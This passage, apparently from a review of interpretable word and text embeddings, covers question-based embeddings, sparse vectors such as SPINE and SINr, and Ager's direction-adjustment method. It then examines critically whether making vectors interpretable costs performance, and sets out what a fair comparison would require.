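The method can therefore describe vectors with unrelated dimensions using the same set of scales. Chersoni and colleagues applied it to count-based vectors compressed by factorisation, to predictive embeddings such as skip-gram, and to the contextual vectors of ELMo and BERT. They also trained classifiers to separate categories, such as living and non-living things, and identified the features that mattered most for each distinction. An embedding's performance on a distinction correlated with how well it encoded those features.

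This gives a more specific explanation than the classifier's accuracy alone, which only shows that the information is somewhere in the vector. But the predicted ratings contain only what the features cover, and the features are too few and too general to replace the embedding. Chersoni and colleagues use the ratings to examine what the embedding contains, not to replace it.

### Yes/no questions

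For whole texts, a dimension can be a question such as "Does the input mention time?", with 1 for yes and 0 for no. In *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions*, Benara, Singh and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write 674 such questions and smaller language models answer them. They call the result QA-Emb.

Researchers used QA-Emb to predict the brain activity of three people who listened to more than 20 hours of stories in a scanner. The comparison included a count-based vector with 985 explicit dimensions. The average correlation between predicted and actual activity was 0.114 for QA-Emb and 0.097 for the count-based vector. For one participant, 29 questions predicted activity better than all 985 word dimensions (0.122 compared with 0.118), and a person can read 29 questions in a minute or two.

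In a search task, however, 2,000 questions did much worse than BM25. The reciprocal rank of the right document averaged 0.45 with the questions and 0.77 with BM25. Combining the two raised it to 0.80. A query often depends on a specific word, which a list of general questions is unlikely to contain.

*A General Framework for Producing Interpretable Semantic Text Embeddings* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2024) introduces CQG-MBQA, a method meant to produce more specific questions. It sorts 6.8 million texts into 5,000 groups. For each group, a language model sees six texts from the group and 36 from outside it, half of them from similar groups, and writes questions whose answer should be yes only for the six. For a group of texts about whales and dolphins, "Does it live in water?" would be a poor question because it also fits sharks, but a question about echolocation would work. Removing weak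 and repeated questions left 9,614.

They measure the effort of reading these vectors by cognitive load, the number of questions with the answer yes for both texts:

cognitive load(u,v) = Σᵢ uᵢvᵢ

The next table gives the average load on seven sets of sentence pairs and the correlation with human ratings on the same pairs, multiplied by 100. "General questions" refers to 10,654 questions written in the style of QA-Emb. AnglE is a dense text embedding.

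| Vectors | Cognitive load | Similarity of sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Word pieces in the text | 6 | 56.2 |
| General questions | 1,467 | 65.2 |
| CQG-MBQA | 449 | 77.6 |
| AnglE | – | 85.9 |

More specific questions improve both measures, but 449 questions would still take seven and a half minutes at one per second. Raising the threshold for a yes reduces the load but also lowers the similarity score.

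Cognitive load also understates what a full explanation requires. For vectors of zeros and ones, the cosine is the number of shared yes answers divided by √(yes₁ · yes₂), where yes₁ and yes₂ are the two texts' total yes answers. If two texts have 900 and 1,000 yes answers and share 449, their cosine is 0.47. The 1,002 questions answered yes for only one text lower the cosine, as *bark* does in the comparison of *dog* and *cat*.

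### A hierarchy of questions

Oda, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions*, reduce the load by arranging questions in four levels, from general to specific. They divide the texts into 40 groups, split each group into five, and repeat this twice more, with the method of Sun and colleagues producing questions for every group. The table gives 100 times the average score on each task:

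| Level | Questions | Similarity | Clustering | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 213 | 66.9 | 26.3 | 6.4 |
| 2 | 861 | 74.3 | 32.6 | 16.7 |
| 3 | 3,462 | 78.8 | 36.9 | 27.3 |
| 4 | 13,914 | 79.3 | 38.0 | 31.6 |
| AnglE | – | 85.9 | 42.1 | 56.2 |

Cognitive load rises steeply from level 3 to level 4, while the similarity score rises by only half a point, so Oda and colleagues consider level 3 the best compromise. Having few questions lowers search scores the most, and even level 4 scores well below BM25, which scores 43.2.

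The hierarchy also allows a person to read general questions while the program compares texts with specific ones. For each specific question, a language model selects a parent one level up that the specific statement seems to imply. If texts share ten yes answers, and those ten questions have only three different parents, the person reads three questions instead of ten. The scores can't change, because the program still uses the original answers.

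The summary can be wrong, though. The same kind of model that made the links estimated that, for most pairs of levels, slightly more than two thirds of the specific questions imply the general question they are linked to. In one published example, a question about whether a text relates to "health or medical conditions" has the parent "Does the article discuss physical or anatomical concepts?" A text about health insurance would fit the first question but not the second. Oda and colleagues have not yet tested on a larger scale whether people find the summaries accurate or helpful.

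### Where the answers come from

In the last two methods, a language model answers the questions for only a sample of texts. Having GPT-4o-mini answer 10,000 questions about the 8.8 million texts in a standard search collection would cost about $245,000. Sun and colleagues instead turn each text into an AnglE vector and train a small classifier for each question to predict the answer from the vector, which lowers the cost to $41.

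The classifiers agree with GPT-4o-mini on 96% of the answers, but high agreement is easier to reach because 88% of the answers are no. When a classifier predicts yes, GPT-4o-mini disagrees 26% of the time. A person reads only the questions for which the classifier predicts yes on both texts. If the errors on the two texts were unrelated, GPT-4o-mini would agree with both of those predictions only about 55% of the time. The figure may be lower for ordinary texts, since half of the texts sampled for each question came from the group the model wrote that question for.

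The shared answers determine the similarity score, so a person can see exactly how the score arose. But a predicted yes means only that the text's dense vector resembles those of texts that got a yes. If AnglE places texts about diet close to texts about disease, a classifier may answer yes to a question about disease for a text that never mentions any disease, and the reason for that answer lies in the dense vector's unnamed dimensions.

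POLAR positions and predicted Binder ratings depend on a dense embedding in the same way. The original QA-Emb is somewhat more direct because the language model processes the text and the question together, but it also makes mistakes. When asked whether texts were about maths research, the models answered yes for most texts from other quantitative fields. All question-based vectors have the advantage that a person can check a single answer by reading the text, whereas there is nothing to check a word2vec dimension against.

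### The list decides what people can see

One objection to all these methods is that a person can see only what is on the list of named dimensions. Anything else is either lost or put under a name that doesn't fit. In search, many different texts look the same when they are described by 213 general questions. POLAR loses no information if it has enough scales, but it can describe *unlock* only with the scales it has.

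Şenel and colleagues reply that Roget's Thesaurus was meant to cover every concept in the language, and that words outside the groups still move to suitable dimensions. However, they obtained 566 groups and could use only 300. They dropped mainly the smallest groups, so the more specialised concepts are most likely to be missing. Other lists can replace Roget's, for example in a model for medical or legal texts.

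Sun and colleagues take the list from the data, so it doesn't depend on one person's idea of what matters. But AnglE also forms the groups that the questions come from, so a distinction that AnglE doesn't capture is unlikely to become a question.

A list of questions is also easy to change. Benara and colleagues had GPT-4 choose the relevant questions from a list of 100 for each of four collections of texts. It kept about 26 on average, and a measure of how well the texts grouped by topic or sentiment doubled from 0.095 to 0.191. This doesn't reveal missing questions, so the researchers suggest showing a language model the examples with the largest errors and having it write new questions about them.

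DensRay avoids the problem by naming only one axis and leaving the others as they are, so a program can still use whatever the list omits. A short list is enough for someone interested in a particular property. To check whether an embedding associates nurses with women, for instance, one can look up *nurse* on POLAR's man–woman scale, where its value is −3.8, towards *woman*. As with *Alaska*, though, that number could change if the other scales did.

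## How much performance is lost as vectors become more interpretable?

Most of the studies so far compare one dense embedding with one interpretable alternative. To find out how performance changes as vectors become more interpretable, researchers have to measure it at several levels of interpretability. Guillot and colleagues did this by reducing, in steps, the number of active dimensions that a person has to read for each word.

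### From 250 active dimensions to ten

Their target is about ten active dimensions, roughly the number of properties people list for a concept or items they can hold in memory. In 1956, George Miller put the memory limit at seven items, plus or minus two. Ten dimensions may still be too many to take in at once, because a person has to read several top words to understand each one, which comes to forty words if each dimension has four.

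Guillot and colleagues trained three kinds of vector: word2vec, SINr (whose dimensions are groups of context words) and SPINE (which rewrites word2vec vectors as sparse ones). They used the British National Corpus (BNC), which had 40 million words after cleaning, and an American collection, the OANC, which had 4 million. In each word's vector, they kept the k largest values and set the rest to zero, lowering k from 250 to 10. For word2vec, they ignored the signs when ranking the values.

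On the BNC, word2vec had 300 dimensions and the two sparse models each had 8,454. About 95% of the values in SPINE were zero, so each word had roughly 420 active dimensions. Before any cutting, a SPINE vector therefore takes longer to read than a word2vec vector.

These are the correlations with human ratings before cutting, averaged over ten training runs. SCWS is a set of 2,003 word pairs that includes nouns, verbs and adjectives.

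| Text and test | word2vec | SPINE | SINr |
|---|---|---|---|
| BNC, MEN | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| BNC, WordSim353 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| BNC, SCWS | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| OANC, MEN | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| OANC, WordSim353 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| OANC, SCWS | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

All three models kept roughly these scores down to about 50 active dimensions. SINr improved slightly, perhaps because its weakest values are mostly noise. With ten dimensions, all the scores fell, and word2vec's fell the most. The paper plots these results as curves without giving exact figures.

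Guillot and colleagues did not expect word2vec to keep performing well when each vector was cut to its 50 strongest dimensions, but a rough calculation makes the result less surprising. If the 300 numbers in a vector follow a bell curve, the 50 largest in absolute value contain about 59% of its squared length, and the shortened vector has a cosine of 0.77 with the full one. With only the ten largest, these figures fall to 21% and 0.46. Two unrelated words would also share about eight of their 50 strongest dimensions by chance, but only a third of a dimension on average if each word keeps ten. Most unrelated pairs then have a cosine of exactly zero, so cosine can no longer rank them.

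### Ones and zeros

In a second experiment, Guillot and colleagues replaced every non-zero value with 1, so that a reader only needs to know which dimensions are active. SPINE and SINr lost a little accuracy on the BNC and more on the OANC, while Word2vec's scores fell drastically.

The procedure causes the collapse because a word2vec vector has almost no zeros. Without cutting, every word gets the same row of 300 ones, and every pair has a cosine of 1. Cutting first makes the vectors differ, but the signs are still lost, so two words with opposite values on a dimension, such as 2 and −2, both get a 1.

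Faruqui and colleagues had converted dense vectors differently, setting positive values to 1 and the rest to 0. Across four embeddings, the average score on seven tests fell only from 71.0 to 69.0. Six of those tests were classification tasks, so the results aren't directly comparable. But they suggest that dense vectors can keep most of their performance in binary form if the conversion preserves their signs, and that word2vec's scores collapsed more because of the conversion rule than because of density.

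### Is there a trade-off?

Guillot and colleagues conclude that there is "not necessarily a trade-off" between interpretability and performance. Their results support this for shortening vectors that are already sparse, but switching from word2vec to a sparse model lowered most of the scores. Before shortening, SINr scored below word2vec on all three tests on both the BNC and the OANC. SPINE scored below word2vec on two tests on the BNC and all three on the OANC.

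SPINE's one win over word2vec, on SCWS, is doubtful. In a later paper by the same group, Prouteau and colleagues used SPINE with 1,000 dimensions, and it scored 0.54 instead of 0.60, below word2vec's 0.57. They describe the gap between word2vec and the interpretable models as at most seven points, which is correct for SINr, but on the OANC, SPINE trailed by twelve points on WordSim353 (0.38 compared with 0.50). The word2vec and SINr scores are identical in the two papers, but one labels them Pearson correlations and the other Spearman, so at least one label is probably wrong.

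The gap on MEN is too large to be due to chance. Scores varied by 0.01 or less between training runs, and with MEN's 3,000 word pairs, the standard error of a correlation of 0.72 is about 0.01. WordSim353 has only 353 pairs, which raises the standard error to about 0.03, so SINr's deficit of 0.03 there could disappear with different word pairs.

The experiment also measured only the performance side of the supposed trade-off. Nobody gave people the shortened vectors to read, so the gain in interpretability is a reasonable but untested assumption. Guillot and colleagues propose testing vector-level interpretability next.

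### The trade-off inside SPINE

Subramanian and colleagues found a trade-off when choosing the settings for SPINE. Settings that made the top words of each dimension more coherent also made the autoencoder worse at reproducing the original vectors, and performance on other tasks suffered. To keep performance acceptable, they set a maximum reconstruction error and chose the most coherent settings below it. SPINE's published scores describe one point on this trade-off.

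The number of dimensions had a similar effect. Interpretability was worse with 500 dimensions than with the 1,000 they chose. It was better with 2,000 or more, but "at a severe cost" to performance on other tasks. The extreme case is a separate dimension for every word in the vocabulary. Each dimension is then perfectly clear, but any two different words have a similarity of zero, so *car* is no closer to *automobile* than to *pear*.

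How much performance is lost depends on the method, and a better method can reduce the loss. Subramanian and colleagues also tried the usual penalty on the sum of the values, which gave less coherent dimensions than their own losses for the same reconstruction error. Adding the loss that pushes values towards 0 or 1 made GloVe vectors 22% sparser and word2vec vectors 67% sparser, with about the same error.

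The severe loss in performance from using many dimensions may also depend on the task. On the BNC, SPINE's scores on MEN and WordSim353 were almost the same with 8,454 dimensions as with 1,000. Subramanian and colleagues saw the loss on other tasks, with different text and settings, and don't give figures for it.

### Similarity against readable directions

Ager (2021), in *Disentangling Low-Dimensional Vector Space Representations of Text Documents*, argues that a dense space can't always represent both similarities and interpretable features well. The features here are directions in document embeddings, not single dimensions. For example, the direction for *scary* comes from a linear classifier that separates films whose reviews contain the word from films whose reviews don't. The direction is perpendicular to the dividing plane, and the order of films along it ranks them by how scary they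 are.

Outliers cause the problem. In Ager's example, a two-dimensional space contains grey circles and squares, with one direction for how light a shape is and another for how square it is. A red triangle resembles none of them, so a method that preserves similarity puts it far from everything else. If it ends up in the far corner, it counts as both the lightest and the squarest shape. Moving it to the opposite corner would correct the rankings but put it next to dark circles, which it doesn't resemble.

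Ager et al. (2018) had already called this an "inherent trade-off" in *Modelling Salient Features as Directions in Fine-Tuned Semantic Spaces*. "Inherent" is too strong for the example, because with a third dimension the triangle could be far from the other shapes and still have low values for lightness and squareness. As with rotated embeddings, the conflict arises because there are more distinctions than dimensions.

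Ager's remedy uses counts to correct the dense vectors. A program groups related words into a feature, such as *gore*, *gory*, *horror* and *gruesome*, counts them in each document and converts the counts into PPMI scores. These scores give the order in which the feature ought to rank the documents. The program then looks for target values τ that follow this order but stay as close as possible to the documents' current values on the direction:

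minimise Σᵢ ( τᵢ − D·vᵢ )², with τ₁ ≤ τ₂ ≤ … ≤ τₘ

Here D is the feature's direction, vᵢ is the vector of document i, and the documents are ordered from the lowest PPMI score to the highest. Suppose four films, in that order, have the current values 8, 2, 5 and 9. The first film is an outlier because it has the second-highest value even though its reviews mention gore least. The closest values that never decrease are 5, 5, 5 and 9, which put the outlier in a tie for last. A small neural network then adjusts all the document vectors and directions to match such targets.

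In a collection of place types described by photo tags, the top places for the feature *dead*, *hole*, *death* were originally *fence*, *steps* and *park*. After the adjustment they were *grave*, *cemetery* and *graveyard*.

To measure the effect, Ager used the rankings as input to decision trees, which sort documents by a series of yes-or-no splits. A tree of depth 1 uses a single feature, so it works well only if one direction closely matches the category. The table gives F1 scores, which are high when a classifier finds most members of a category with few false alarms:

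| Task | Depth 1 | Depth 3 | Unlimited depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup topics | 0.44 → 0.50 | 0.42 → 0.47 | 0.43 → 0.44 |
| Film genres | 0.40 → 0.57 | 0.49 → 0.56 | 0.52 → 0.51 |
| Film review sentiment | 0.76 → 0.78 | 0.82 → 0.80 | 0.80 → 0.79 |

The smallest trees, which are also the easiest to read, gain the most. Sentiment prediction hardly improves because the features found in those reviews were mostly themes rather than opinions. Trees with no size limit gain little, and with some other embeddings they lose more. For example, on newsgroup topics, the score for Doc2Vec, which adapts word2vec to whole documents, fell from 0.44 to 0.41. Ager attributes this to the adjustment, which specialises the space towards the selected features and distorts the rest.

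This is indirect evidence for the trade-off. Ager argues that the adjusted vectors capture similarity less well, but didn't measure this. Ager also didn't have people judge the features, and suggests an intrusion test as future work.

### Results side by side

The next table pairs interpretability with performance for one experiment from each study. Percentages are intrusion scores, and correlations are multiplied by 100.

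| Study | Change | Dimensions | Interpretability | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murphy and colleagues | SVD to NNSE | 300 → 1,000 | 46% → 86% | about equal |
| Luo and colleagues | skip-gram to OIWE | 300 → 300 | 33% → 95% | MEN +4 |
| Sun, Guo and colleagues | CBOW to sparse CBOW | 300 → 300 | DistRatio 1.09 → 1.39 | SimLex-999 +6, analogies −4 |
| Faruqui and colleagues | four embeddings to sparse overcomplete | 48–300 → 500–3,000 | 57% → 71% | average of seven tests +4 |
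| Park and colleagues | skip-gram, rotated | 300 → 300 | DistRatio 1.26 → 1.48 | ratings and analogies unchanged |
| Subramanian and colleagues | word2vec to SPINE | 300 → 1,000 | 26% → 75% | WordSim353 −6, classification +0.5 |
| Şenel and colleagues | GloVe with thesaurus groups | 300 → 300 | 28% → 71% | ratings +3, grammatical analogies −1 |
| Mathew and colleagues | word2vec to POLAR | 300 → 1,468 | original not tested | MEN −1, analogies −4 |
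| Templeton | fastText to word equations | 300 → about 3,000 | 31% → 80% | film reviews +1, analogies −68 |
| Prouteau and colleagues | word2vec to SINr | 300 → 8,454 | no matching test | MEN −6, WordSim353 −3 |

These figures show no consistent relationship between interpretability gained and performance lost. OIWE gains 62 points on the intrusion test and also scores higher on MEN, while SPINE gains 49 points on the intrusion test and loses six on WordSim353. The rows can't be ranked against each other because the studies differ in much more than interpretability.

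### What distorts the comparisons

In six of the ten rows, the interpretable vectors are longer than the dense ones. Faruqui and colleagues tried different lengths for their sparse GloVe vectors, and the average score rose steadily until the vectors were ten times as long as the originals. So some of their four-point gain probably comes from the extra length.

None of that gain comes from the readable axes. For the classification tasks, Faruqui and colleagues used logistic regression with a penalty on the squared length of the weights. This classifier would be just as accurate if the sparse vectors were randomly rotated, because its weights could rotate with them without increasing the penalty. Rotation doesn't change cosine similarities either. When either kind of score changes, it is because the method changes the vectors in some other way, such as by adding dimensions or discarding information.

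The measured loss also depends on the choice of tests. Guillot and colleagues used only similarity ratings, but analogies are often more sensitive, as they were when Yamagiwa and colleagues shortened vectors on ICA axes. Templeton's vectors would show almost no loss if tested only on film reviews.

Performance can also mean speed and storage, where sparse vectors often have an advantage. In *Decoding Dense Embeddings* (2025), the index of a dense search model takes up 26 GB, while a sparse version's index takes up 1.27 GB and is about six times as fast to search on an ordinary processor. But sparse vectors can take a lot of computation to produce. On the BNC, SPINE used about 70 times as much processor time as word2vec.

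The measured performance loss may be too low because the collections of text were small. Guillot and colleagues chose well-documented collections so that they could trace where a dimension came from, but 4 or 40 million words is little for word2vec. Sahlgren and Lenci found that word2vec gains more from extra text than PPMI does, so its lead over SINr might also grow with more text. The results from the two collections don't settle this, because the gap is wider on the larger one for MEN but narrower for the other two tests.

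Unequal tuning can bias these comparisons in either direction. Guillot and colleagues selected the SPINE model with the best similarity scores and the SINr setting that performed best, but ran word2vec with settings from an earlier paper, so word2vec's true lead may be larger than their figures suggest. Ager chose the settings that produced the best trees after the adjustment, which may exaggerate the adjustment's benefit.

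*Explanations that Transfer* has a similar problem. Its sparse vectors beat the original dense embeddings at searching medical texts similar to the training data. But the sparse autoencoder had been trained on medical texts and on matching questions with documents, so this extra training, rather than sparsity, may explain the improvement. On texts less similar to the training data, the sparse vectors lost less performance than their dense counterparts, which is better evidence that sparse vectors can retain their performance.

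Intrusion scores are also hard to compare across tests. SPINE scored 75% in its designers' test but 36% in the French one. *Decoding Dense Embeddings* avoids this problem by testing both kinds of vector in the same way. The original dimensions of a search model scored 46% on its intrusion test, and the features of a sparse autoencoder scored 86%.

Some comparisons don't measure interpretability. *LDIR* (2025) describes a trade-off across text embeddings, with bag-of-words vectors as the most interpretable and trained dense embeddings as the most accurate. Its own method, which represents a text by how closely it relates to a set of example texts, falls between the two. The ranking by interpretability is a plausible judgement, but bag-of-words vectors are also older, simpler and untrained, so we can't conclude from their low scores that interpretability is the cause.

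### What a fair comparison would look like

A fair comparison would vary one restriction, such as the penalty on non-zero values, from zero upwards and measure both interpretability and performance at each strength. All the vectors would come from the same large collection of text and have the same vocabulary and total number of dimensions. Every method would get the same number of tuning attempts, on data kept out of the final tests. Several training runs would show how much of each difference is due to chance.

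The performance tests would include ratings, analogies and classification. Classification would also require a randomly rotated copy of each set of vectors. If a classifier did better with the readable vectors than with their rotated copy, the readable axes would be helping. If it did worse with both than with the dense vectors, the method would have lost information.

People would take the same intrusion test on every set of vectors, without knowing which set they were seeing. The comparison would also need a test of whole vectors. For example, people could see the top words from each of a word's ten strongest dimensions and choose which of five words the list describes.

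Şenel and colleagues come closest to answering this question. They trained GloVe with and without named dimensions on the same text, at 200, 300 and 400 dimensions. At every size, the version with named dimensions performed about as well as ordinary GloVe and was much more interpretable by their automatic score. They also varied the weight of the thesaurus groups, but people judged only one of these settings.

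Collecting human judgements at every step would be affordable. Testing three methods at five strengths, with 300 word lists for each combination and three judges per list, would require 13,500 answers, 2.5 times the 5,400 that Subramanian and colleagues collected for SPINE.
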